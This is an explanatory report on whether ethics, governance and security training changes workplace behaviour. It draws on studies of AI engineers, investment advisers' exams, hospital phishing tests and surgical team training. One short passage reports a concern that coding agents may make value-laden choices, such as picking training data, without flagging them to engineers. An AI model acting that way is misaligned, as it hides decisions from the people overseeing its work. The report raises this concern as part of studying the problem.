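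In terms of the five links described above, these managers learned something, used it and changed a decision, but the last link failed because the change did not reduce the harm. A course that teaches staff to recognise AI bias could have the same effect if it never teaches them to ask what the alternative is. The pessimistic article may have discouraged that question, since its readers seemed less inclined to look up the existing process when they had to click for it. Showing managers the comparison had more than twice the effect of either article. This is encouraging for course designers, because people can learn to compare a system with whatever it replaces. However, the managers were making recommendations about imaginary companies, and they might react differently if their own budgets were at risk.

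In the second study, managers read an expert's report for or against the AI. The expert had a PhD in either sociology or physics, and the physicist's report also repeated its points in mathematical notation without adding any new argument. The physicist's report lowered support for adoption by a further 0.21 standard deviations when the expert opposed the AI, and raised it by a further 0.27 when the expert favoured it. Managers gave the same advice more weight because it looked more expert, and a certificate could have the same effect on how they treat its holder's advice.

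### Stories about an engineer's own system

The most informative recent experiment began with observations of a technology company where training had failed. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing the company, which wanted all its teams to practise responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, safety, transparency and similar concerns. Its governance team had written templates and training modules and coached data scientists in person.

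The data scientists mostly ignored the training, templates and coaching available to them. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation when filling in a design template. Another team completed its templates after the work was done, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, he or she immediately said the project had none. The study covered a single company, and the researchers saw meetings rather than daily work, but it is a clear case of box-ticking.

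Nahar and colleagues suspected that familiar news stories were part of the problem, because staff had heard so much about racial and gender bias that they assumed responsible AI concerned nothing else. They therefore built a tool that writes vivid, unexpected stories about harm that an engineer's own project could cause. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs neglects the one lift that a disabled employee depends on, because few people use it.

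Twenty-nine practitioners, most of whom had no particular commitment to responsible AI, took part in a test of the stories. Everyone first listed possible harms from their own system without help. For a second list, some read plain stories that an AI model had written from a simple prompt, and others read the vivid ones, which were of similar length. Readers of the plain stories spent 8.3 minutes on the second list, up from 7.5 on the first. Readers of the vivid stories spent 16.6 minutes, up from 5.4. They also found 1.4 new categories of harm on average, compared with 0.3 in the other group.

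These differences are large for a small study, and they fit the pattern among McNamara's students, but here participants were randomly assigned. They show that a good prompt can make indifferent engineers think harder for a quarter of an hour while a researcher in the room asks them to think aloud. The evidence that anyone's system changed is much weaker. Nahar and colleagues wrote to 25 participants two months later, and nine replied. The six who had read vivid stories described steps such as recruiting a more diverse group for data collection or checking data for safety before training a model. The other three reported vaguer plans or no changes. Participants who had acted were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked their accounts.

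For the five participants who already promoted responsible AI at work, the vivid stories made little difference to how many harms they found. This matters for voluntary certificates like the AIGP, because the staff who sign up are probably much like these five. The engineers with the most to learn would never apply, and if their employer makes them take the course, they may treat it as the data scientists treated their templates.

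Other recent studies of ethics training provide less evidence. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), small groups discussed ethical problems in technology design with the help of AI agents. Their survey scores for awareness of ethical issues rose by 1.43 standard deviations from before the session to straight after it, but a survey taken that soon cannot measure training transfer. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) describes eleven trial sessions of a three-hour course. Only one session was for AI researchers and engineers, and 15 took part. Most of the others were for ethics reviewers and students.

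Since Cowgill and colleagues ran their experiment in 2019, many engineers have also begun leaving much of their programming to coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) lists as an open question whether developers notice fewer ethical issues when they work this way, and warns that agents may make decisions that involve values without flagging them. If an agent picks the training data, an engineer who knows how to check it may never see that there was a choice. Training engineers may not be enough to prevent this, since even trained people sometimes rely on faulty AI advice.

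### Why AI staff say they lack both skill and time

The review by Deng and colleagues covers far more people than these experiments, though in less controlled conditions. Its 161 studies date from 2019 to August 2025. Researchers interviewed AI practitioners in 106 of them, usually a few dozen per study, and used surveys or workshops in others. Such studies are poor at establishing causes, but they are better at identifying obstacles at work, which a homework assignment leaves out.

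Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who had never considered that fairness or transparency were relevant to their work, but in later studies most could explain why these mattered. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Companies have also created dedicated jobs, such as AI ethics specialist and responsible AI engineer, and several now routinely test for fairness. Some count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

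Some of this apparent progress may be due to who agreed to be interviewed. Nahar and colleagues argue that research on responsible AI has mostly reached people who already care about it, and on their own visit in 2023 they found data scientists who did not. But the 26 repeat interviews are stronger evidence of progress, because the same people took part both times.

Awareness has not made practitioners skilled enough. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners, including those whose job is responsible AI, lack the expertise to do it well. The mistakes are quite basic. In one study, engineers tried to make a model fair to women by deleting the column that recorded sex. This often fails because other columns, such as occupation, can reveal the same information. Deleting the column also makes it harder to check for bias. In another study, practitioners ran every fairness measure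 in a software toolkit without knowing what the measures meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. In a third, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour in a model.

A good course could correct all of these errors, and an exam could test for them, but they are more technical than the AIGP's published sample questions. Engineers also struggle to explain test results to managers and lawyers, who struggle to turn a policy into instructions that an engineer can follow. For this problem, a general certificate like the AIGP may be more useful than a technical one, because it gives lawyers and engineers some common vocabulary.

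More than 120 of the 161 papers also report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than building and releasing products, so at least 81 must report both problems. Practitioners describe understaffed teams, and deadlines set by product managers that leave time for only a superficial check for bias. Their leaders often resist precautions that would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners burn out, and others move to work that their company values more. The pressure is worse at start-ups, which may not survive a slow release.

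These counts measure how often a problem comes up in the literature, not how many companies have it or how much harm it does. They come largely from research in Western countries and on older kinds of AI. Only nine of the papers included participants from Asia, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier AI companies because so little exists. People may also find it easier to tell an interviewer that they lack time than that they lack skill. Even so, researchers using different methods have reported the same two complaints for six years, and Nahar and colleagues saw both indifference and deadline pressure firsthand at the company they observed.

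The two complaints, one calling for courses and the other for more power for safety staff, are compatible, because a course changes more decisions when the team listens to objections. In the invented company described earlier, where the team heeds half of all objections, a course that doubles the gap in knowledge between certified and uncertified staff changes two more decisions a year. If the team heeded only one objection in ten, the same course would change only 0.4 more decisions a year, a fifth as many, for the same price.

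Giving staff more authority could make matters worse if they delete the wrong column or reject an AI system without looking at what it would replace. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend regular training for each role instead of a single introductory course. They also want companies to build reviews into the steps before a launch, with dedicated staff and a clear route for raising concerns.

Few companies will provide that authority just because their staff are better informed. Practitioners in the reviewed studies found that their leaders paid attention when customers asked for something specific, such as an explanation of how a model reaches its results, or when a law required it. Certification could create similar pressure if large customers refused to buy from suppliers without certified staff, but a supplier could meet that demand without changing its deadlines. It would be harder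 to satisfy customers who also asked which releases the certified staff had delayed, and why.

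## The US investment adviser exam: when less ethics content meant more misconduct

The experiments on engineers measured what people chose or built soon after instruction. In US finance, researchers can follow advisers for years, because a public database lists the exams each adviser has passed and any later complaints and penalties.

In *Can ethics be taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) used such records to study an exam whose content changed in 2010. Advisers who had passed the older version, which had more questions on rules and ethics, were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct than those who had passed the newer one. This is strong evidence that the content of a professional exam can change how people behave at work, but advisers work under a licensing system that AI governance lacks.

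### Two versions of one exam

A financial representative in the United States mostly carries out trades for clients. Representatives who want to sell investment advice must first register as investment advisers, which involves passing exams, including the Series 66. The North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), a group of state and other local regulators, designs the Series 66, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) administers it. People who pass it have worked as representatives for five years on average, according to *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least* (Sutherland, 2020).

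The rules and ethics questions cover record-keeping, how advisers may charge, when they may hold a client's money, and their duty to put the client's interests first. The technical questions cover financial markets and types of investment. Examples in NASAA's *Series 66 Outline June 2023* (2023) include calculating a rate of return and comparing a share's price with the company's earnings.

Rules and ethics made up 80% of the exam until the end of 2009 and 50% from January 1, 2010. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) explain in a follow-up study, *Supervisor Informal Authority and Employee Financial Misconduct*, that NASAA made the change after survey respondents asked for more testing on technical subjects. The reason had nothing to do with how advisers were behaving. If NASAA had been responding to a change in misconduct, it would be hard to tell cause from effect.

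*Yes, ethics can be taught* (Beasley, 2019) cites a guide that recommends 75 to 100 hours of preparation for the Series 66. If candidates divide their time in proportion to the questions, those who took the old version spent about 23 to 30 more hours on rules and ethics than those who took the new one. That difference may be nearly as large as the preparation for the entire AIGP, an AI governance certification for which the IAPP advises at least 30 hours of study.

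### Why the researchers compared colleagues in the same office

The study covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and representatives who worked at US firms between 2007 and 2017. Its data came mostly from BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database, which lists each person's employers, exams, exam dates, complaints, dismissals and court cases.

In the follow-up, Kowaleski and colleagues counted only six kinds of record as misconduct, because a complaint alone does not prove wrongdoing. These were final rulings in civil, criminal and regulatory cases, customer disputes that ended in an award or a settlement, and departures from a job after allegations. The most common incidents were unsuitable investment recommendations (21%), misrepresentation (18%) and unauthorised activity (15%). Investment fraud accounted for 8%.

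Comparing everyone who passed the old version with everyone who passed the new one would be misleading, because the two groups may work at different kinds of firm. In this invented example, the exam has no effect at all:

| Invented firm | Misconduct among old-exam advisers | Misconduct among new-exam advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firm | 4 of 800 (0.5%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Aggressive firm | 4 of 200 (2%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
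| Both firms together | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 17 of 1,000 (1.7%) |

Within each firm, the two groups commit misconduct at the same rate. The old exam appears to halve misconduct in the totals only because the aggressive firm did most of its hiring after 2010. The researchers avoided this error by comparing advisers with the same employer, in the same location and in the same year. Location matters because local norms, customers and enforcement differ between cities, and the year matters because a falling market may prompt more customers to complain.

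Experience could also distort the comparison, since people who passed before 2010 have usually worked in finance for longer. The researchers controlled for this too, which was possible because people take the exam at different points in their careers. For example, two colleagues who both entered the industry in 2005 took different versions of the exam if one passed in 2009 and the other in 2011.

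### How much misconduct the old exam prevented

Sutherland describes the one-fourth reduction as applying to any given year after the exam. How many incidents that prevents depends on how common misconduct is. The follow-up provides a rough base rate: in an average branch, 1.0% of employees were involved in misconduct each year. If that is also the rate for advisers who passed the new version, the rate for those who passed the old one is:

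1.0% × (1 − 0.25) = 0.75%

The difference is 0.25 percentage points, or one adviser in 400 each year. This is approximate, because the 1.0% includes representatives who never took the Series 66 and weights small and large branches equally.

On the same assumptions, 400 candidates would spend a total of 9,000 to 12,000 hours studying rules and ethics instead of technical material to prevent one case of misconduct a year. Beasley reports that the effect was still present years after the exam. If it lasted ten years, that would be 900 to 1,200 hours per case. The worst cases lead to millions of dollars in fines and repayments, so preventing one of those could justify the time.

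Candidates would otherwise have spent those hours on technical subjects. Sutherland notes that advisers with more technical training might make better recommendations, and that the study did not assess this. An honest adviser who recommends a bad investment can still cost a client a lot of money. The study therefore can't show which version of the exam was better for investors overall.

The absolute effect is small because recorded misconduct is rare. If an AI company made a serious mistake in 20% of its projects, a course that prevented a quarter of those mistakes would prevent one in one project out of 20. But nobody knows whether such a course would have a similar proportional effect on AI staff.

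### Could something other than ethics training explain the difference?

The result could be a selection effect if different kinds of people took the two versions. Candidates could not choose a version directly, but those who knew about the change could hurry to take the exam in 2009 or wait until 2010. In their follow-up study, Kowaleski and colleagues therefore excluded everyone who passed between October 2009 and March 2010. Excluding a longer period did not change their conclusions.

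A more technical exam might also attract or pass different people. Advisers can qualify through another exam, the Series 65, and BrokerCheck does not show who failed or was put off. The researchers concluded that selection did not fully explain the result. They also took great care to control for differences in upbringing, gender and early career experiences, according to *Can ethics be taught*, a summary from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped.

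Some doubt remains because everyone with the old version qualified before 2010. Those who were already selling advice during the 2008 financial crisis may have learned caution from the crisis rather than from the exam. But many of their colleagues with the new version were also in the industry then, as representatives. Randomly assigning candidates to one version or the other would resolve this doubt. Without that, comparing colleagues who qualified before and after a fixed date provides about the best evidence possible.

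Even if the exam did change behaviour, it may have done so only by telling advisers what the rules were. An adviser who has never studied the limits on charging clients can break them by accident. To test this explanation, the researchers looked separately at 18,754 incidents of theft, fraud and deceit, which anyone should know are wrong. Advisers who had passed the old version were also less likely to commit these. Beasley adds that the exam did not directly address some of the acts, such as theft and forgery.

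Given that result, ignorance of the rules is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the exam did not necessarily improve anyone's values. Someone who studies the rules closely may also learn how regulators catch and punish offenders. In MIT Sloan's *Can ethics be taught?* (2019), a press release about the study, Sutherland suggests that ethics training can make people value their reputation more and make misconduct weigh more on their conscience. An AI governance course could appeal to the conscience of AI staff just as well, but it would have trouble making them fear for their licence, because they don't have one.

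The old exam also combined rules with ethics, so the study does not show which of the two had more effect. But it suggests that weeks of studying can have an effect that a few minutes with the ACM's code of ethics did not have on software developers.

### Beginners changed most, and some left bad firms

The least experienced advisers responded most to the exam's content. Those who had worked in the industry for several years, or had already committed misconduct, responded little or not at all. MIT Sloan calls this "priming", meaning that people who encounter the material early are better prepared to behave well later.

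Requiring experience, as ISACA does, probably makes an AI governance certificate a better signal to employers. But if AI staff resemble advisers, ethics training has the most effect on people who are new to the work, so a certificate that excludes them will train the people least likely to change. The AIGP doesn't require experience, but it also has no ethics domain.

Walsh reports in *Can ethics be taught?*, an article for MIT's business school, that the version of the exam often made no difference at firms where misconduct was common. This fits the five links between a certificate and a safer system, because a person can know what is right and still not act on it if everyone around them does the opposite. Ethics training may therefore fail at the companies that most need it.

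After news broke in 2016 that the bank Wells Fargo had opened millions of fake accounts to meet sales targets, advisers who had passed the old exam were the most likely to leave. Across the industry, advisers who had passed the old exam were 6.5% more likely to leave firms that would later have a major scandal. The difference is small. If 100 of every 1,000 advisers who had passed the new exam left such a firm, 106 or 107 of every 1,000 who had passed the old one would leave.

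Sutherland reports that when more of these advisers left a firm in one year, a scandal was more likely to break there the next. Employees often see the early signs, such as aggressive sales practices or hiring people with bad records. Regulators could treat departures as a warning and, in principle, watch for the same pattern among safety staff at AI companies. But people also leave for better pay, so a few departures would be weak evidence of misconduct.

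Employees who leave a firm in protest may make it less safe, since the people who remain tolerate more misconduct. In the invented AI company described earlier, a certified employee who resigns over a dangerous release is no longer there to object to the next one. The resignation protects the public only if it persuades the company to change or alerts someone outside who can intervene.

### Training the person in charge

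In their follow-up, Kowaleski and colleagues studied supervisors of local branches, many of whom had also taken the Series 66. They compared single-supervisor branches of the same firm in the same year. Branches whose supervisor had passed the old version of the exam had less misconduct, and differences in supervisors' experience did not explain this.

Here one person's training seems to have affected how others behaved. Supervisors can influence staff because they hire them, investigate complaints and decide who stays. The study found that differences between supervisors explained 2.3 times as much of the variation in branch misconduct as differences between firms, though under the strictest comparison the two mattered about equally. Supervisors mattered far more than firms at branches over 500 miles from headquarters, where senior managers find it harder to monitor staff.

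Good supervisors may end up at good branches anyway, and the authors call their evidence on supervisors' ethics training a starting point for further research. Still, the evidence gives AI companies a reason to train the managers who approve releases as well as the specialists who advise them. A trained manager can delay a launch without first having to persuade the team to act on an objection, as a certified engineer would.

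### What a licence adds to an exam

Even in a licensed profession, employers do not always punish misconduct. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that 7% of US financial advisers had a misconduct record, rising to more than 15% at some of the largest firms. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms then hired some of them, which partly undid the punishment. Roughly a third of the advisers with records were repeat offenders.

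These firms could have looked up an applicant's record on BrokerCheck, so a public record keeps offenders out only if employers care about it or a regulator intervenes. Hiring decisions matter because employees with a misconduct record are about five times as likely as others to commit misconduct.

A licensed adviser nonetheless faces three pressures that the holder of an AI governance certificate largely escapes:

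| | Investment adviser | AIGP holder |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to work | Must register before selling investment advice | Needs no certificate to work in AI governance |
| Public record | BrokerCheck lists complaints, penalties and dismissals | No comparable record of AI staff |
| Worst professional penalty | A ban from the industry | Loss of the certificate |

The IAPP can revoke a certificate for misconduct, and its *Appeal Form* (2025) gives the holder 30 days to challenge the decision. Someone who loses the AIGP can keep the same job if the employer agrees, whereas an adviser whom regulators ban cannot, even with the employer's support. Regulators may also get involved before an adviser qualifies, since NASAA's *Series 66 Exam Study Guide* (2023) warns that NASAA may report people who compromise the exam to state regulators and the police.

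Both groups in the main study worked under this licensing system, so the licence cannot explain the difference in misconduct between them. But the difference might not have appeared without it, because ethics questions may work partly by reminding candidates of their legal duty to clients and of what they could lose by breaking it. The study compared two exams, both with a large share of rules and ethics, and found less misconduct among advisers whose exam had more. It did not compare advisers who took an exam with advisers who took none, so it cannot show the effect of the whole exam, let alone the effect of an exam that isn't tied to a licence.

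Financial misconduct also differs from most harm caused by AI. An adviser who forges a signature is a single wrongdoer with a single victim, who can discover the loss and file a complaint under the adviser's name. When a hiring system wrongly rejects older applicants, the cause may be decisions by a dozen people, none of whom intended it, and the applicants may never learn why they failed. Ethics training could still help those people, but they would need to recognise a harm that nobody has reported to them. The adviser study provides little evidence about that skill, because most people who steal from a client already know what they are doing.

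The IAPP's revisions of its exam could make a similar study possible. Its yearly changes are smaller than NASAA's single change of 30 percentage points, but a researcher could compare colleagues who passed before and after a larger revision. Their employers would need to have kept records of safety problems that could be matched to exam dates.

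## Phishing training at a hospital system: courses completed, little protection gained

In phishing, a fraudster sends an email that seems to come from a trusted source to get the recipient to open a harmful link or type in a password. Employers use two kinds of training against it. Annual awareness courses teach all staff about security with videos and quizzes. In embedded training, the employer sends staff fake phishing emails, and only those who click the link see a page explaining the mistake.

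Phishing training does not lead to a professional certificate, but it lets researchers see unusually clearly whether people apply what they were taught. An email system logs every click, whereas investment advisers' records show misconduct only if somebody detected it. Employers can also choose at random who receives the training. Employees always decide for themselves whether to click and don't have to persuade a team before leaving a link alone, so these experiments mainly test whether people know what to do and then do it.

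### Ten fake emails and 19,500 employees

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, for eight months in 2023. Each month, the hospital sent every employee, from doctors and nurses to accountants, one of ten fake phishing emails as a test.

It also divided the staff at random into five groups of nearly 4,000. In four of them, people who clicked saw a training page. The page gave either general advice or advice about the email that had just fooled them, and presented it either as text to read or as questions to answer. In the fifth group, the control, people who clicked saw only an error message.

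On average, the four trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. This difference is statistically significant but small compared with the differences between emails. The table shows the failure rates for five of the ten emails.

| Subject of the fake email | Control group | Four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
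| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

Over the eight months, 56% of the staff clicked on at least one fake email. Hundreds of people clicked on the eighth after avoiding the first seven.

The average of 1.7 points includes people in the trained groups who had never clicked and so had never seen a training page. The effect on those who had seen one is probably larger. The error message may also have made some people in the control group suspicious, which would make the training look slightly less effective than it was. But an employer who pays for embedded training gets the average effect, because only staff who fail the test see the training.

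Every employee had to take the annual course, so there was no control group. Ho and colleagues instead compared staff by how recently they had taken it. Those who had finished the course within the past month failed phishing tests about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. A training effect that never faded is an unlikely explanation, because in earlier studies people's scores on security quizzes fell back to their starting level within about five months.

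*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) compared this kind of course with no training. The study covered 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm, most of whom watched training videos and took a quiz. About half of the trained staff also did interactive exercises. Everyone then received one fake phishing email within three months, and 10.5% of trained staff clicked on it, compared with 9.8% of untrained staff. Of the phishing experiments, this one most closely resembles a course with an exam at the end. Only 462 people were left untrained, so the study could easily have missed a benefit of two percentage points, though probably not a large benefit.

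### Why staff learned so little

Staff at the hospital formally completed only about 24% of the embedded training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. People seeing a training page for the first time completed it about as rarely as those who had seen one before, so boredom with repeated training does not seem to be the reason.

The annual course had a much better completion rate. In an average month, 84% of employees were up to date with it, because the hospital's HR system kept assigning it. A training department that looked only at completion would rate the annual course a success and the embedded training a failure, although only the embedded training has evidence of any benefit.

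In the most favourable result, people who had completed a page with questions were 19% less likely to fail a later test than people who had seen one without completing it. The hospital chose at random who saw these pages but not who finished them, so the difference may be a selection effect. People patient enough to answer every question may also read emails more carefully.

Ho and colleagues offer some evidence against that explanation. If careful people simply tend to finish things, those who completed the text pages should have done better too, and they didn't. But finishing a text page only takes scrolling down and pressing a button, so it is a weaker sign of a careful person. We can't tell from the study whether the questions taught people something, and the hospital could find out only by getting a random half of the staff to finish them.

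### Harm at one company and benefits at others

Experiments elsewhere have produced conflicting results, and *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) still calls the value of phishing tests with training "hotly-debated". The most worrying result comes from *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022), an ETH Zurich study of 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months. Only half of them saw a training page if they fell for a fake email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more of the eight emails, compared with 647 in the other half.

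The company had assigned people at random, so the training page probably caused the difference. A false sense of security might explain it. Among survey respondents who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the IT department had just stopped a real attack. But only 151 people completed the survey, and it could not test this explanation.

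The ETH group then tested which part of the training matters. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three fake phishing emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. Some people who failed a test saw a training page. Others received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean mandatory training. This email contained no instruction on recognising phishing.

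| After failing a test | Failed at least once | Failed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 people | 10 people (7.9%) |
| Training page | 151 people | 1 person (0.7%) |
| Warning email, no training page | 136 people | 2 people (1.5%) |

The warning worked about as well as the lesson. Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training helps by reminding people of the threat, and that its content adds little. In interviews, most people who had failed repeatedly said they closed the training page once they realised it was a test. The few who read it felt they already knew the advice. Requiring the training after a second failure made no detectable difference, but few people failed twice, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

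The warning also contained a threat, which may explain part of its effect. *Phishing feedback* (Bender, Horn and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment at a manufacturing company that punished people for failing a phishing test. Those who failed received a visit from the security team, temporarily lost access to the company's internal network and had to explain themselves in writing. The failure rate on the next test fell by 25 percentage points.

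The experiment by Bender and colleagues themselves covered about 11,000 employees of a US health company. People who fell for a fake email saw a page that told them so and gave advice. Two weeks later, 40% of them fell for a second email, compared with 50% of those who had seen no page. That effect looks about six times as large as the one in San Diego, but it applies only to people who had already failed once, roughly 9% of the staff in the study. Across everyone, it comes to less than one percentage point:

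10 points × 0.09 = 0.9 points

The company also wrote to people who had simply ignored the first email. A week after the test, it congratulated them and asked them to report suspicious emails in future. Their failure rate on the second test was 20%, compared with 22% for similar people who had heard nothing. The effect is small, but about 80% of the staff belonged to this group:

2 points × 0.80 = 1.6 points

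By this estimate, a friendly reminder to people who had not fallen for a phishing email prevented more failures than advice to those who had. Together, the two messages lowered the failure rate by about 2.5 percentage points, fairly close to the result in San Diego.

Timing may explain much of the remaining disagreement. A reminder that wears off after a few weeks should help most when the next test comes soon, and the results roughly follow that pattern:

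| Experiment | Typical gap between tests | Effect of training or feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues | Two weeks | Fewer failures |
| Lain and colleagues, 2024 | At least two weeks | Fewer repeated failures |
| Ho and colleagues | About a month | Slightly fewer failures |
| Lain and colleagues, 2022 | About two months | More repeated failures |

Lain and colleagues suggest this explanation for the studies that found no benefit. It does not explain why training would do harm. The experiments also differed in their emails, training pages and staff, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

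If reminders are what works, the problem is mostly inattention. Many of the people the ETH group interviewed could list the signs of a phishing email but had clicked anyway because they were rushing through a full inbox. The reminder about biased data did little to reduce bias in the engineers' programs, probably because a reminder helps only people who already know what to do. An AI company whose staff have passed a good course may therefore gain more from reminding them when they choose training data than from repeating the course every year.

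Phishing training may be too pessimistic a comparison for AI governance training in one respect. People decide whether to click in a few seconds, while a team may spend weeks choosing a dataset or preparing a release, so it has more time to remember a lesson.

### A warning on the email did more than a lesson

The ETH group's 2022 experiment also tested a change to the email program. A third of the employees saw a short banner saying that each fake email looked suspicious, a third saw a longer one that gave reasons, and a third saw none. Employees without a banner clicked 3,964 times. Those with the short banner clicked 1,427 times, or 64% less. The longer banner was not significantly better than the short one.

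No training programme in these experiments had an effect nearly that large across a whole workforce. The size of the banners' effect is uncertain, because the company put them only on its own fake emails, and some employees may have learned that a banner meant a test. In real use, a filter would also miss some attacks and flag some legitimate emails.

Ho and colleagues likewise think hospitals would get more for their money from technical protection. One example is a password manager that fills in a password only on the genuine website, which protects even people who don't notice that a site is fake. An AI company could similarly use a tool that blocks a model's release until somebody has attached its safety test results. The company would still need people who can judge whether the tests were any good, because the tool could not.

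### Easier tests can make training look effective

Many companies judge their training by whether staff fail fewer phishing tests over time. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, which covered more than 1,300 employees of 20 related companies, and credited continuous testing and mandatory training with halving failures within six months. Everyone had to take the training, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The fake emails also varied, from two that fooled nobody to one that fooled 36% of its recipients. The training may well have helped, but the study cannot separate its effect from changes in the emails or anything else that happened that year.

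The San Diego figures show how misleading such a comparison can be. Suppose a company trains everyone with the general text page, then tests them with the vacation email in January and the evacuation email in June. At the hospital's rates, failures would fall from 30.6% to 8.3%, and the company could announce that training had cut them by nearly three-quarters. But without any training, failures would have fallen from 31.0% to 11.7%. The easier email accounts for 19.3 points of the 22.3-percentage-point drop, and the training accounts for three at most.

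A company can lower its click rate, by accident or on purpose, by sending test emails that are easier to spot. Rozema and Davis found that click rates rose from 7% for easy emails to 15% for hard ones. They warn that a company aiming for a rate of around 2% could reach it with emails much easier to spot than the attacks it faces.

Comparing trained with untrained staff can instead make training look harmful if the company trains only those who fail a test. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 tests of 19,341 university staff. People who had clicked on one fake email, and had therefore seen a training page, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Those who saw the training were more likely to click in the first place, which makes it look as if the training doubled the risk.

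After adjusting for such differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The increase almost disappeared when the page used an emotional appeal and urged people to report suspicious emails, so content may matter more than the ETH follow-up suggests. But the study was not randomised, and every click led to a training page, so the researchers could not separate the page's effect from the click's.

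Only a randomly assigned untrained group that takes the same tests at the same time guards against both errors. Firms that sell training have little reason to pay for such a comparison. In their talk *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, Dameff and Mirian (2025), two of the researchers behind the San Diego study, ask whether vendors should be the ones to collect and analyse the data.

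AI governance training has the same problem, and companies could use the same solution. An employer could choose at random which engineers to certify first, plant a known flaw in a practice dataset, and compare how many certified and uncertified engineers report it.

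## Surgical teams: training that went with fewer deaths and a mandate that did not

A nurse who suspects that a surgeon is about to make a mistake has to say so, and the surgeon has to listen. Studies of surgical team training therefore test more of the steps between a course and a safer result than studies of phishing training do.

Deaths after surgery fell by 18% at US veterans' hospitals that trained their surgical teams, compared with 7% at those that had not yet trained theirs. In Ontario, where hospitals had to report publicly how often they used a safety checklist, deaths did not clearly fall. Practice and coaching may explain the difference, but neither study can separate the effect of a course from the effect of a new working routine.

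### What research on workplace training has found

Psychologists combine studies of training in meta-analyses, which average the results and usually give larger studies more weight. Because one study may count errors and another quiz points, they first convert each result into an effect size:

effect size = (trained average − untrained average) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose untrained staff average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, and trained staff average 66. The effect size is 0.6, and a typical trained person does better than about 73% of the untrained. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

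Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (2003), in *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations*, combined 397 results from research published between 1960 and 2000:

| What researchers measured | Number of results | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Whether trainees liked the course | 15 | 0.60 |
| What they knew afterwards | 234 | 0.63 |
| How they behaved at work | 122 | 0.62 |
| Results for the organisation, such as productivity | 26 | 0.62 |

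The averages are almost identical, but the rows mostly come from different studies of different courses, so they don't show how much of what people learned carried over to their work. In 17 cases where researchers measured both knowledge and behaviour, the effect was a third smaller on behaviour (0.44) than on knowledge (0.66). Arthur and colleagues suggest that some trainees had no opportunity to use their new skills, or worked in places that did not support their use.

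These averages may overstate the benefits of training, since 393 of the 397 results came from journal articles, and journals are less likely to publish studies of courses that failed. The effects also varied widely, with the paper's 95% interval for knowledge running from −0.53 to 1.79, so the average is a poor guide to any particular course. Only one of the 397 results came from training that relied entirely on on-site methods, and Arthur and colleagues left out team training.

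Later meta-analyses found that team training had positive effects. *The effectiveness of teamwork training on teamwork behaviors and team performance*, by McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues, covered 72 programmes and included only controlled studies. *Saving Lives*, by Hughes, Gregory and colleagues (2016), found effect sizes between 0.37 and 0.89 for team training in health care. It covered 129 studies and 23,018 people, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Team training for healthcare staff can reduce patient death, medical errors*. Medical Xpress' *Team-trained health care staff can reduce patient deaths by 15 percent* (2016) reports reductions of 15% in patient deaths and 19% in medical errors.

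Hughes and colleagues also found support for a sequence in which people learn something, use it at work, and thereby improve the organisation's results. This resembles the path described earlier for AI certificates, from knowledge to use to lower risk. But safety training in general is less well understood. In 2025, Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues wrote in *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* that organisational research had yet to examine critically how far such training affects outcomes. They collected 666 effects from 157 studies to examine this.

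Few employers contribute to this evidence. In a 2002 industry survey that Arthur and colleagues cite, 78% of organisations asked trainees for their opinion of a course, and 7% measured the course's effect on the organisation.

### When people use what they learned

The safety of an AI system depends on what people do on an ordinary day, which may differ a lot from the best effort that an exam measures.

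Blume, Ford and colleagues (2010), in *Transfer of Training*, combined 89 studies of what leads people to apply their training. People applied more of it when they were able, conscientious and motivated, and when their workplace supported them. Motivation and the workplace mattered more for open skills, such as leadership, which people can apply in many ways, than for closed skills, such as operating a computer program. Noticing a risk in an AI system and arguing for a delay are open skills, so the value of AI governance training probably depends heavily on where people work afterwards.

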